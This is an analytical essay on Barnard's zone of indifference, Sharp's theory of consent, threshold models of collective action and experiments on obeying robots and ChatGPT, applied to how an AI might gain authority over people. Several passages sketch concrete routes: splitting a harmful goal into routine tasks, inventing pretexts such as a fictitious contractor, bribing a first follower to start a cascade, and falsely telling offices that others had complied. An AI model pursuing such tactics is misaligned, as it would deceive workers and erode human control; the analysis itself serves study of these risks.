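Barnard distinguished two reasons for accepting orders from a particular person. Under authority of position, people accept orders from whoever holds a senior post, even someone they think little of, because they assume the holder can see more of the situation than they can. Authority of leadership belongs to people whose knowledge and judgement others respect regardless of rank. When one person has both, subordinates will accept orders far outside their zone of indifference.

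Inside a firm, an AI system could acquire both the authority of a position and the authority that comes from respect. The firm gives it something like a position by sending work orders through it, and it might gain the staff's respect by correctly predicting for a year which lorries would be late. It would then have more than Hume allowed the wise man without a public character, who had only his wisdom. That respect is also a danger, because workers who trusted the system about lorries might then trust it on matters about which it had no information. But Barnard thought that people withdraw this kind of authority from anyone who shows ignorance of their conditions, so the system might lose it after a few instructions to collect goods from an aisle that closed last month.

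Acceptance also depends on how an order arrives. Barnard called this the objective side of authority and, according to Zanda (2018), thought it very important for executives because the lines of communication hold the organisation's structure together. He held that everyone should know what these lines are, and that every member should have a formal one. The lines should be as short and direct as possible, and messages should not skip anyone along the way. The people who pass on messages should be competent. The line should never break while the organisation is at work, so somebody has to stand in for an absent manager. Every communication should be authenticated.

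To authenticate an order, the recipient needs to know that the sender holds the post, that the post covers orders of this kind, and that the order came from that post. Barnard saw swearing-in ceremonies and formal notices of appointment as ways of telling people who holds a post and what the post allows its holder to do.

If acceptance is all that gives an order authority, a forged order has authority as soon as the recipient falls for it. The authentication rule is meant to fill this gap in the theory by ensuring that the recipient accepts only orders the organisation really gave. Impersonators depend on authentication failing.

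A worker may have trouble authenticating orders even from an honest AI system. A password or digital signature can show that a message came from his employer's system, but he also needs to know what the employer allows the system to decide, such as whether it is in charge of the fire alarms.

### A pallet, an alarm and an entry pass

Suppose a warehouse gives its workers handsets, and an AI system sends them instructions under its own name. It tells a worker to move a pallet from bay 4 to bay 9. He understands the message and has a forklift, and moving goods is both the warehouse's purpose and how he earns his living. He may not know why the pallet should go to bay 9, and he does not care. The order would fail only if something was wrong with it, for instance if the pallet was too heavy for the forklift.

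Next the system tells him to disable the fire alarm on the loading dock. He understands the order and can carry it out if he has the key. But disabling the alarm would endanger the goods the firm stores, so the order seems similar to the one to blow up the pump. He might also be in the building when a fire starts, or lose his job for switching off the alarm. The order should therefore fail Barnard's conditions on both purpose and personal interest. If he is unsure, he will probably ring his supervisor.

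But warehouses sometimes switch off alarms, for example when builders are raising dust. If the message adds that a contractor will be drilling until noon, it may satisfy both conditions even if there is no contractor. Barnard's advice to explain orders that look wrong therefore helps dishonest senders as much as honest ones.

Then the system tells him to cancel a colleague's entry pass. In most warehouses he would not have access to the list of passes, so he would be unable to comply. If he did have access, he might reason that firms cancel passes when they dismiss people, and that she may have been dismissed. But cancelling passes is not his job, and he would have to face her friends in the canteen. The colleagues who would have told him to get on with moving the pallet are likely to ask who decided this. He should refuse, or at least insist on hearing the order from a manager.

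None of the four conditions requires the sender to be human. A human manager who sent the same three messages would have the same difficulties with the alarm and the pass. The worker may hate taking orders from a machine. In Barnard's scheme, that dislike is one more burden to set against his wages, and it narrows his zone of indifference. He may also think that his employer would never let software cancel anyone's pass, and so doubt that the order serves the organisation's purpose. He might lose both attitudes after several years with the system.

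The conditions also apply to each order separately. If bay 9 is in front of an emergency exit, the worker blocks the exit by following the most ordinary of the three orders, and he may not notice if he never uses that door. Someone who would refuse to cancel a colleague's pass might still block her way out with a pallet. A system could get something harmful done by dividing it into tasks that each seemed routine to the person doing them, as long as nobody saw enough of the tasks together to become suspicious.

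### The need for a wage

The condition about personal interest is easy to meet when the recipient cannot afford to lose his job. In 1938, when Barnard's book came out, more than a tenth of American workers were unemployed. The packer's job is worth £80 a week more than his best alternative, perhaps because his employer is generous or perhaps because the only other warehouse in town has closed. Either way he goes to the cold store, and Barnard would say that he has accepted the order. The main objection to the theory is that it understates this dependence on wages and so makes domination look like agreement.

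Several critics have made parts of this case. The historian James Hoopes complained that Barnard's picture of power flowing from the bottom up ignores that an executive's job is sometimes to control and repress subordinates. Theilmann (2022), in *The Functions of the Executive by Chester Irving Barnard*, criticises him for treating an organisation as though it worked well for everyone in it. Galicia Osuna, in *Apuntes críticos a propuestas básicas de Chester Barnard*, finds his model of the organisation as cooperation inadequate. *Incorporating the contrary* accuses Barnard of dividing his subject into pairs of opposites to legitimate the dominance of formal organisation in society.

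Barnard's remarks on prejudice give the critics some support. He wrote that personal aversions based on race, nationality, colour and class often seem pernicious, but are on the whole based on "a sound feeling of organization necessities". The group feeling he relied on to keep people cooperating could evidently also exclude people, and he was fairly comfortable with that.

The best reply uses Simon's version of the zone. *The Concept of Authority* starts from the problem that Barnard bases authority on the subordinate's consent, although superiors in fact have the last word. It answers that a subordinate decides on different premises at the boundary of the zone and inside it. At the boundary, he presumably thinks about what he would lose by refusing and whether he could find other work. Inside it, he treats the order as settling the matter. Coercion and consent can therefore coexist in the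 same job. A packer's need for money may determine how far his zone extends, even though he isn't thinking about money or feeling threatened when he moves a pallet.

This reply preserves the theory's ability to predict what people will do, but it does not show that they agreed freely. "Acceptance" is still a misleading word when someone obeys because they have no other way to pay the rent.

Barnard later seems to have put less weight on authority and more on responsibility. Walsh and Brady's *Chester Barnard revisited* traces this change through his later work and his letters to Friedrich Hayek, Michael Polanyi and others. In the warehouse, a worker who feels responsible for the building may move a pallet away from the emergency exit without being told to, and may leave the alarm on despite an order to turn it off.

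People's zone of indifference could also be wider for an AI's orders if the AI controls something they need. When a firm lets software decide who gets shifts, it gives the software that kind of control over workers, and AI systems that manage people would have more of it.

### Routine and unusual orders from an AI

If Barnard was right, people in an organisation will follow routine orders from an AI without much question, but will hesitate over unusual ones and ask somebody about them. The content of an order, and whether it came through the usual channel, should generally matter more than whether a machine sent it.

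The sceptic's doubts are much stronger about an AI giving orders to strangers than about one giving orders to a firm's employees. A passer-by who gets a message telling him to move a pallet has no job to protect, no shared purpose with the warehouse and no colleagues waiting for him to do it, so he will most likely delete the message.

Workers cannot check every order. A worker who receives 120 orders in a shift and spends five minutes checking each would need ten hours. So he has to save his questions for the orders that seem odd, and the zone of indifference lets him do this. He must also ask someone who knows the answer. Calling a number that came with the suspicious message is useless, and on a night shift with no supervisor, only the system that sent the order may be available to answer.

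Practice also changes which orders seem odd. Suppose that every Tuesday the system tells the worker to switch off the alarm for a genuine test. The first time, he calls his supervisor, who confirms it. By the tenth Tuesday he has stopped calling, and he will probably switch the alarm off on the eleventh even if nobody has arranged a test.

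## Sharp: rulers depend on cooperation, and how far this is true

In his three-volume *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), Sharp argued that rulers get their power from the people they govern, who can take it away by refusing to cooperate. His theory rests on the difference between one person refusing and everyone refusing. A warehouse can dismiss one worker who refuses to switch off a fire alarm, but if everyone on the shift refused, the managers would have to do it themselves, assuming they knew how. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) is his own short version of the 1973 book.

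La Boétie had said much the same four centuries earlier, but he didn't explain how refusing to obey would bring down a tyrant. Sharp tried to work out what subjects supply to a government and what happens to the government when they stop.

### Six sources of power

Nobody, in Sharp's view, is powerful by nature. A ruler has to direct other people's behaviour, draw on large resources, punish those who resist him and run a bureaucracy. Sharp put what he needs under six headings:

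1. Authority: how widely and how strongly people accept his right to command.
2. Human resources: how many people obey him or give him special help, and how they organise themselves.
3. Skills and knowledge: what those people know how to do.
4. Intangible factors: habits of obedience, a shared faith, a sense of mission.
5. Material resources: property, money, natural resources, transport and communications.
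6. Sanctions: the punishments he can use against his own subjects and against other rulers.

A ruler rarely has all of these in full or none of them, and his power rises and falls with his access to them. The more closely he tries to control people's lives, the more help he needs.

In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), Brian Martin, who both admires and criticises Sharp, lists the seven reasons for obedience that Sharp gave in 1973. People obey out of habit or from fear of punishment. They may feel a moral obligation, expect to gain by it, or identify psychologically with the ruler. Some orders fall within what Barnard had called a zone of indifference. Some people obey because they lack the confidence to disobey.

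Sharp called all of this consent, and he counted passive acquiescence as well as active support, so his "consent" means little more than compliance. Of the seven reasons, only moral obligation clearly involves a belief that the ruler is entitled to give orders, though people who identify with the ruler may also believe this. So Sharp, like Weber, gives little support to the sceptic's claim that people follow commands only from sources they accept. His theory does support the claim that a ruler who loses enough helpers can do nothing, whatever their reasons were for helping.

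### What happens when people stop

Suppose a president cancels an election he was going to lose and tells everyone to carry on as before. Judges and mayors announce that he is no longer president. Sharp thought that open defiance like this weakens a ruler's authority further by showing people how weak it already is. Some may transfer their loyalty to a rival government.

When many people stay away from work, a ruler loses human resources and has fewer people to deal with far more disobedience. If the absentees include the few technicians who can run the electricity grid or the state payroll, he also loses skills that nobody else has. Technicians can also withhold their skills without refusing openly, by doing their jobs badly on purpose. The habit of obedience weakens each week this continues. Strikes at the ports and in the customs offices cut off his money and fuel.

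The president still has the police, so he orders arrests. But police officers need wages and petrol too, and they may carry out their orders slowly or not at all. Even willing officers can only punish people, and a railway worker in prison can't drive a train. Sharp argued that punishment produces obedience only when people fear it enough to go back to work, a point Martin restates in *Power in Nonviolence Theory*.

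This argument does not apply to every ruler. A ruler who wants trains driven gains nothing by locking up the drivers, but one who only wants certain people out of the way can lock them up without needing their cooperation. Johan Galtung, a founder of peace research, similarly objected that some rulers do not depend on the people they oppress.

Sharp wrote that disobedience thwarts a ruler in proportion to how many people and institutions refuse and how much the ruler depends on them. He also insisted that refusal must be widespread, continue under repression and involve organised groups, because a united government can deal with scattered individuals one at a time.

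According to Sharp, governments facing resistance most often grant some of the demands without changing their minds, because they calculate that this is the best they can do. Occasionally the resisters persuade them. Sometimes defiance spreads so far that a government has to give in while it still has some power left. In the extreme case, which Sharp did not expect for most governments, the government collapses so completely that no coherent body is left to surrender.

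Repression can make things worse for a government. When soldiers beat people who do not fight back, bystanders may join the resisters, and some soldiers may begin to doubt their orders. Sharp called this political jiu-jitsu, and it was one of his practical reasons for telling resisters to stay nonviolent.

### Pillars of support

People usually withdraw help from a government as members of a union, ministry, church or regiment rather than one by one. Sharp called such bodies "loci of power" when they could act independently, and thought that a society with many strong ones could control its rulers far better than a society of isolated individuals.

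Activists now usually talk about pillars of support, the institutions and groups whose cooperation keeps a ruler in power. Commons Library's *Pillars of Support* credits the idea to Robert Helvey, a retired American infantry officer who met Sharp at Harvard in the late 1980s. Helvey (2004) devotes the second chapter of *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict* to the pillars, but he says the first four chapters are based on Sharp's work or derived from it. So Sharp supplied most of the theory, and Helvey turned it into a way of examining a particular government. CANVAS (2016), a training manual for activists, teaches the pillars right after its lesson on consent.

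Helvey asks what the police, the military, civil servants, the media, business, young people, workers and religious organisations each do for the government, and what might make them stop. He thinks the police are often easier to win over than the army because they live among the people they police. He repeats a story from Sharp, who had studied the Norwegian resistance to German occupation. Norwegian policemen ordered to arrest a man first told his family the day, hour and minute when they would arrive. The police carried out the order, but the Germans did not capture him.

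Governments can reduce their dependence on a doubtful pillar. Helvey writes that the governments of Burma in 1988 and China in 1989 brought in army units from outside the areas where people were protesting. Similarly, a government that owns the oil industry needs less tax from the public. Such governments still need the soldiers from another province or the engineers on the rigs, but they have chosen people who are more likely to cooperate. Helvey's method is also useful for analyzing an AI system, because asking which groups it would need and what each would have to do is more informative than asking whether "people" would obey it.

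### Arendt on power and violence

Hannah Arendt reached a similar view of government through different reasoning. In *On Violence* (1970) she defined power as the ability of people to act together. It belongs to a group, never to one person, and lasts only as long as the group stays together. Violence, by contrast, depends on instruments. A robber with a gun can make a roomful of people lie on the floor, which is power in the ordinary sense but not in Arendt's.

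Arendt called power and violence opposites. In her view, the extreme form of power is everyone against one person, and the extreme form of violence is one armed person against everyone. She thought that governments tend to resort to violence when they are losing power, and that violence can destroy power but cannot create it. Sharp, by contrast, listed sanctions among the sources of power. The disagreement is partly about words, because Arendt also thought that even the most brutal ruler needs supporters, such as secret police and informers. She thought only an army of robot soldiers might change this.

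Arendt was less hopeful than Sharp about what unarmed people could achieve. She wrote that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin or Hitler. That is consistent with her theory, since soldiers who act together against a crowd have power as well as guns.

In another essay, "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship", Arendt objected to the word "obedience". As Audrey Watters summarises it in *Authoritarianism and the Agentic State (and Andor)*, Arendt argued that adults who carried out the Nazi government's policies were supporting it, and that saying they merely obeyed makes them sound like children. Watters is writing about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, and asks whether people who rely on them are in control or are giving way to a greater authority.

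Arendt's argument works better as a claim about responsibility than as a description of motives. A worker who blocks a fire exit on the system's orders has helped to block it, and Arendt would not let him pass all the blame upwards, as Barnard's workers could. But he may obey without supporting the system, because he is afraid of losing his job or assumes that somebody has checked.

### The record of campaigns since 1900

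If governments need the cooperation of the people they govern, those people should sometimes be able to bring them down without weapons. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated objective within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. They counted it as a limited success if it won significant concessions, such as limited autonomy, but not its full objective.

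Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the record to the end of 2019. By then there had been 628 campaigns, 325 of them mainly nonviolent. Of the 628, 565 had ended. For the newer figures, Chenoweth used a slightly different test of success, which requires a campaign to succeed within a year of its peak.

| Outcome | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2006 (Stephan and Chenoweth) | 53% | 26% |
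| Success, 1900–2019 (Chenoweth) | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

The overall rates hardly changed, but nonviolent campaigns have recently succeeded far less often than in the 1990s, when about 65% did. Chenoweth mostly blames the movements, which have become smaller, while granting that governments have learned to infiltrate them and provoke them into violence. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak. Since 2010, the figure has been 1.3%.

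Chenoweth also thinks that recent movements rely too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes and mass civil disobedience. Sharp's theory would predict that such movements struggle, because people who march on Saturday and go to work on Monday still supply nearly everything the government needs.

In their 2008 study, Stephan and Chenoweth looked separately at the armed forces, which they call a regime's most important pillar. They counted only large, systematic breakdowns in carrying out orders, not ordinary desertions. Among campaigns that met with violent repression, such defections more than quadrupled the chances of success. They occurred in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. This fits Sharp's theory well, but almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without them. In some of those cases, officials or other civilians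 may have withdrawn their support instead, as Stephan and Chenoweth suggest happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

They had predicted that nonviolent campaigns would be better at causing defections, but found no significant effect when they tested this directly. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that unarmed campaigns often win than it is for any particular account of how they win.

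The data also leave out would-be nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed at the start, which Stephan and Chenoweth call their main limitation. They asked experts to suggest missing failures, but the experts may not have heard of them either. Of every 100 nonviolent campaigns on the list, 53 succeeded. With about 104 unrecorded failures per 100 listed campaigns, that rate would fall to 26% (53 out of 204), the same as for violent campaigns. It would take more if failed violent campaigns are missing too. That is a large number, but failed movements in closed countries can easily go unrecorded.

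Stephan and Chenoweth also compiled their two lists from different sources. They started the nonviolent list from the literature on nonviolent movements and took most of the violent list from records of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They classed a campaign as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence, so a peaceful movement that was losing and then took up arms could be counted as a violent failure. People also choose their methods, and may be more willing to try a strike when the government is already weak. Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns still do much better after allowing for the type of regime, its military capacity and its use of repression, but no such adjustment can include everything the organisers knew about their own government.

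Even a perfect list would test dependence only indirectly, because one can say that a government that fell after a general strike depended on the strikers, and that one that survived faced too few of them. Chenoweth notes that people often call a regime unshakeable until it falls, and weak afterwards. To avoid such hindsight, a researcher would have to estimate in advance how much a government needed its dockers, clerks and police, and then check whether their refusal did the predicted damage.

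Governments with armies have repeatedly lost to unarmed people, even when most of the population did not take part. But these governments also often win. In Bahrain in 2011, the government crushed a nonviolent movement. In Syria the same year, Bashar al-Assad answered one with military force, which led to a civil war.

### Power without a ruler

Martin's main objection is that Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects, while much of the power people live under does not belong to a ruler. He gives the example of factory workers who dislike their employer and decide to set up production somewhere else. They can do this in principle, but the new site probably belongs to somebody, who calls the police, and the old company easily hires other workers. The owner is constrained too, because he may go bankrupt if he is generous and his competitors are not.

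Patriarchy is even less like a system of commands. Martin argues that men's power over women involves upbringing, expectations about how each sex should behave, the division of labour, discrimination, harassment and violence, and that no one can end all of this by withdrawing consent. McGuinness (1993) took up patriarchy in *Gene Sharp's theory of power*, a feminist critique of Sharp's idea of consent. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone is both a superior and a subordinate, so it is hard to say who the ruler is.

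The loci of power are not always on the side of the ruled. Workers created trade unions against fierce opposition, but Martin points out that many unions later acted to control their members and opposed unofficial strikes. After the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, which people won mostly by nonviolent means, the state quickly became repressive again, partly because the new rulers could use the Shah's bureaucracy and armed forces. This fits Weber's view that a bureaucracy readily works for whoever gains control of it.

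Sharp's defenders have several replies, many of them made by Martin. Knowledge, technology and, with some stretching, bureaucracy and patriarchy fit among the six sources. Sharp never promised that nonviolent action would work. Some critics also misread him. Koen Koch argued that modern states have concentrated so many sources of power that losing popular support would hardly matter, but Martin answers that Sharp counted the officials, police and soldiers inside the state among the people whose consent it needs. Martin also defends the theory on practical grounds. A theory of capitalism may be more accurate and still leave an activist with no idea what to do, whereas Sharp's theory suggests whom to approach, and good organisers usually know the local structures anyway.

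These replies defend the theory better as a guide to action than as an explanation. Classifying patriarchy under "human resources" does not explain why it lasts. The objection matters for AI because a system might come to shape people's lives through prices, habits and technical standards that no one experiences as orders. Refusing to cooperate would then be much harder, because people would have to find out what they were cooperating with and agree on something else to do.

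### Obeying because other people do

Martin's factory workers stay where they are partly because each expects the others to stay. Several writers explain obedience mainly by this kind of expectation. The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *One for All* (1995) that people gain power by coordinating, and that a government most people dislike can survive if they have no safe way of acting against it together.

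Suppose a prison has 1,000 prisoners and 20 guards, and each guard can stop one escape. If a single prisoner runs for the gate, the guards will catch him. If all 1,000 run at once, the guards can catch only 20, so each prisoner has a 98% chance of getting away. Every prisoner would like to be part of a mass escape, but a prisoner who expects the others to stay in their cells will stay in his. The guards can therefore keep control even if no prisoner thinks they have any right to hold him.

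The same reasoning can apply to the guards. One guard who refuses the governor's orders will lose his job, and the other guards may lock him up. If all of them refuse, the governor has no one to enforce his orders. Hume said that a tyrant's helpers need a reason to help him, and each helper's reason may be fear of the other helpers. Hume was still right that the arrangement depends on some opinion, but it may only be an opinion about what one's colleagues will do.

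People in this position also have good reason to hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, and used it in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Citizens who hated communist rule had pretended to accept it, so neither the governments nor their opponents knew how many would join a protest. Once some people spoke up safely, it became less dangerous for others to do so. On this view, obedience is poor evidence of support, and a government that looks secure may be close to collapse without knowing it.

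Helvey reports behaviour of this kind, though he explains it in Sharp's terms. He writes that civil servants depend on the government for their living, and that few can oppose it openly until they see that its other pillars have seriously weakened. When protesters seized the Serbian parliament in October 2000, the army did not intervene. Helvey thinks this was partly because the protesters were clearly winning.

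The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown how much can depend on one person. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. The same model applies to 100 officials who might refuse an order. Each official has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must refuse before he will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one official at each number.

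The official with threshold 0 refuses on his own. The official with threshold 1 sees one refusal and joins him. That makes two, which is enough for the official with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have refused. But if just one official were different, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the first official would still refuse and nobody would join him, because everybody else would be waiting for at least two refusals. The government would then dismiss him.

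The two groups are almost identical. The average threshold is 49.5 in the first and 49.51 in the second, a difference too small for an opinion poll to detect. But someone who saw only the results would probably conclude that the first government was hated and the second widely accepted.

The example is deliberately fragile. If there were 200 officials, two at each threshold, changing one of them in the same way would not stop the refusal from spreading. The people in Granovetter's crowd can see one another, but officials work in separate buildings and may not hear about a refusal for days. A government can exploit this by dismissing the first person who refuses before the others find out. A clerk who quietly refuses by losing a file on purpose avoids punishment, but his colleagues don't know he has refused, so his refusal doesn't prompt them to join.

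Sharp cared so much about independent organisations because he knew that isolated people are easy to defeat. But he describes a ruler's power as resting on consent, which is an odd word for the obedience of the 1,000 prisoners. All of them would rather be free, and none is foolish or servile for staying put. Thresholds explain better than consent why hated governments can last for decades and then disappear within a month. Sharp's six sources of power are still needed to explain why mass refusal hurts a government once it happens.

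### How an AI could become the one that everybody follows

If people sometimes obey because they expect others to, an AI can be obeyed even when nobody thinks it legitimate. Suppose a hospital uses a program to assign its operating theatres. The surgeon, the nurses and the anaesthetist all think software should have no authority over where they work. The program assigns the surgeon to theatre 3 at nine o'clock. She goes because the patient and the rest of the team will be there, and she can't operate without them. The others go for the same reason.

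The surgeon benefits from being in the right room, but it would be harder to get her to follow an order to cancel every operation on patients over 70. She might refuse regardless of what her colleagues did, and if she complied, it would probably be because she feared the consequences of refusing alone. Somebody would have to be ready to punish her, such as a hospital director who expected his own superiors to back the program. An unwelcome order therefore works only if people expect both that others will comply and that anyone who refuses alone will be punished.

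If a program with no place in the hospital emailed the same list to the same people, nothing would happen, because neither the surgeon nor the nurses would expect the other to act on it. Any newcomer, human or artificial, faces the same difficulty. On the first day nobody expects anyone else to obey an unknown AI, so nobody has the reason to obey that comes from expecting others to. This gives the sceptic a better argument than the one about entitlement.

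Granovetter's arithmetic can also show how obedience spreads. Suppose each of 100 officials will follow the AI's orders once a certain number of colleagues do. This threshold is 1 for two of the officials, and the other 98 have thresholds from 2 to 99, one at each number. Without a first follower, nobody obeys. But if the AI pays one of the two officials with threshold 1, the other joins, then the official with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are following its orders. Real officials' thresholds would not be so evenly spaced, and many officials might refuse to follow a machine however many colleagues did. Still, the AI could start the process with far less money or persuasion than it would need to win over everyone individually.

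Whether officials obey depends more on what they believe their colleagues have done than on what those colleagues did. An AI that handled all the messages between offices could tell each office that the others had already complied, and could delay news of any refusal. Officials could discover this by phoning one another or talking over lunch, but only if they had some way of talking that the system did not run. This is a modern reason for Sharp's insistence on independent organisations.

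An AI could avoid the problem of the first follower by giving its orders through an office that people already obey. The staff of a tax authority have watched one another carry out its instructions for years, so each will expect the others to carry out the next one, at least until somebody has reason to ask where it came from.

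## Experiments on orders that people know come from a machine

The sceptic's third premise is that people do not accept an AI system as entitled to command them. Researchers have been testing this since at least 2013 by giving people orders that they know come from a machine, usually for tasks that are dull or cost them a little money. Several of these experiments borrow from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's at Yale University in the early 1960s, in which a man gave the orders.

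### The human baseline

Milgram told volunteers they were helping study punishment and learning. Whenever a man in the next room got an answer wrong, the volunteer had to give him an electric shock, beginning at 15 volts and going up one switch at a time to 450. The man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake, but the volunteer could hear him protest. If a volunteer wanted to stop, an experimenter in a lab coat told him to go on. In the standard version, 65% of volunteers went to 450 volts. Some said later that they had doubted the shocks were real, so the figure may overstate how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger when told to.

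Milgram then changed the authority and left the task alone. He moved the study to a run-down office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, with no visible link to Yale, and just under half of the volunteers still obeyed to the end. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. Some volunteers assured him that they were raising the voltage while they were really giving the weakest shock. (Distance does not always protect people, since nurses in a field study were ready to follow an unknown doctor's telephoned order.)

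In another version, the experimenter left before saying how strong the shocks should be. A man who seemed to be just another volunteer suggested raising them step by step, and about a fifth of the real volunteers followed him to the end. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on, nobody reached 450 volts, and almost everyone stopped as soon as the disagreement began.

Of these authorities, the ordinary man most resembles an AI system with no recognised standing. He wanted the same thing as the experimenter, in the same laboratory and supposedly for the same science, but it wasn't his experiment. Obedience fell by about two-thirds, to one person in five. That supports the sceptic, although one in five is still a lot if whoever gives the orders needs only a few people to obey.

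Milgram thought that his volunteers had come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that the volunteers identified with the scientific project and were trying to help it. Part of their evidence is how reluctant volunteers responded to the experimenter's set phrases. Most of these asked the volunteer to continue or told him that the experiment required it. The last, "You have no other choice, you must go on," was the closest to a direct order, and volunteers who heard it generally refused.

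This reading would explain why obedience was fairly high in the run-down office, which was still doing research, and so low when two experimenters quarrelled, since the volunteer no longer knew what would help. Someone might likewise do what a robot tells her because she cares about the research, without thinking the robot has any right to give her orders.

### Renaming files for a robot

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran a similar experiment with a robot, using a boring task instead of electric shocks. Two of the researchers also described it in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants changed file extensions from .jpg to .png on a computer, supposedly to supply data for a machine-learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. For half of the participants,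 the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a laboratory coat, and for the rest it was a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice.

Anyone who tried to stop heard up to four prods, starting with "Please continue. We need more data" and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." 86% of people with the human and 46% with the robot kept going until the researchers ended the session at 80 minutes. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some thought it might be broken but carried on anyway.

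According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers introduced the robot, Jim, as a highly advanced artificial intelligence that they were testing for the engineering department. In fact, a person in the next room controlled it.

The 40-point gap may partly reflect differences other than being human or machine, because the man was also bigger than the robot, seemed older, and wore a laboratory coat. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports follow-up experiments that compared robots with different bodies, and a robot that seemed to act on its own with a remote-controlled one. About half of the participants kept working after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor its apparent autonomy had a detectable effect, and Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggested that its perceived authority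 might matter more.

Researchers at SWPS University in Poland also found that people obeyed a robot supervisor less than a human one and worked less efficiently under it.

Presenting a robot as an authority can make it less persuasive. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a robot advise people on tasks, introducing it as either an authority or a peer. Participants answered, heard the robot's suggestion and answered again, and the researchers measured how much the robot had changed their answers. Saunderson told Popular Science, in *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, that they had expected the authority to be more persuasive but found the opposite. He attributed the result to legitimacy, since people have to believe that an authority is rightful.

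Another possible reason he gave in the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* is that a domineering robot may feel threatening. The aversion seemed particularly strong among men. But Saunderson and Nejat measured changes of mind, which Weber would have called influence rather than obedience.

Hou, Lee and Jung (2023) put a human and a robot in competition and found that power strengthened the robot's influence, whereas another experiment found that authority weakened it. Each participant made decisions with a human and a robot, and the researchers put the human, the robot or neither in charge. Participants more closely followed whichever was in charge, even though they generally liked the human better.

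*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews the wider literature on robot authority and describes the results as mixed. One study it cites found that people complied more with a robot that they thought had greater authority than the experimenter. Another found that people complied more with a robot security guard when it seemed more human. A third found that people were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered, and might not accept its authority to punish at all. The third result matters for AI rulers because unpopular orders usually need some penalty to enforce them.

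### A rule that costs money

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports the best recent test of whether people care that a rule comes from a machine. In December 2025, 977 Americans took part online, playing a game called the coins task.

A participant sees 20 coins, each worth 10 cents, and one disappears every second. She can press a stop button at any time and keep what is left, so if she presses it immediately she gets $2. The screen also shows a minus sign, which will turn into a plus sign at a time she doesn't know in advance. The rule is to press the button only after the sign has changed.

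The sign changes after 12 seconds, when eight coins remain. Someone who follows the rule therefore gets at most 80 cents and gives up at least $1.20. Breaking the rule brings no penalty and harms nobody. It also saves no time, because participants have to wait until the 20 seconds are over either way. They had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before they could start.

Suri and colleagues told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule. They told the other 490 that another American user of Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, had chosen it. About the same share followed the rule in each group, 64.3% for ChatGPT's and 63.9% for the human's, although the researchers had expected more people to follow the human's.

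Participants had to identify the source of the rule correctly before playing. Afterwards, those given the human's rule agreed more strongly that it had felt as though it came from a real person. Participants also felt closer to a fellow Prolific user than to ChatGPT, with average ratings of 5.7 and 3.9 on an 11-point scale. Yet the source of the rule made no detectable difference to how many people followed it. A difference of a few percentage points could have gone undetected in groups of this size, but the statistical tests ruled out one larger than 6.7 points.

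Suri and colleagues also asked participants what they would do if they knew how other people behaved, or what other people thought.

| If this share of other people… | would follow ChatGPT's rule | would follow a human's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% follow the rule | 44% | 47% |
| 81–100% follow the rule | 66% | 70% |
| 0–20% disapprove of breaking it | 44% | 44% |
| 81–100% disapprove of breaking it | 74% | 80% |

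None of the differences between ChatGPT and the human in this table is statistically significant. Other people's behaviour and opinions mattered much more than the source did, as the coordination theories predict. Each extra point on the scale of how close people felt to the source went with about two percentage points more compliance in these hypothetical cases, for ChatGPT as well as for humans, but closeness did not reliably predict what people did in the game.

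These answers also roughly measure the thresholds in Granovetter's model. About 31% of the people given ChatGPT's rule would follow it however few others did, and about 22% would not follow it however many others did. Another 31% became more willing as the share of followers rose, and the rest gave less regular answers. Nearly a third of people were therefore prepared to go first, at least for a rule this trivial, even though an unknown AI is supposed to have trouble finding its first follower.

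Neither rule setter had any right to give participants orders, although the title calls both "authority figures". The human was an anonymous user of a survey website. ChatGPT's rule did about as well as that person's, but it might have done much worse if compared with a rule from the participant's employer or a police officer.

The researchers came up with the rule themselves. In an earlier study, they asked 291 Prolific users whether they would impose it, and 28% said yes. They put the same question to ChatGPT in 100 separate sessions, and it said yes in 45. The statement that ChatGPT chose the rule was therefore true only in the limited sense that it had sometimes agreed to impose it. The researchers also ran the game and paid the participants.

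### Robot leaders and legitimacy

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, made one member of a team its leader, whereas Suri and colleagues gave nobody a position. In three experiments, a total of 431 participants worked online with a virtual robot to decide how to allocate resources under uncertainty. The leader controlled the final decision and the bonuses.

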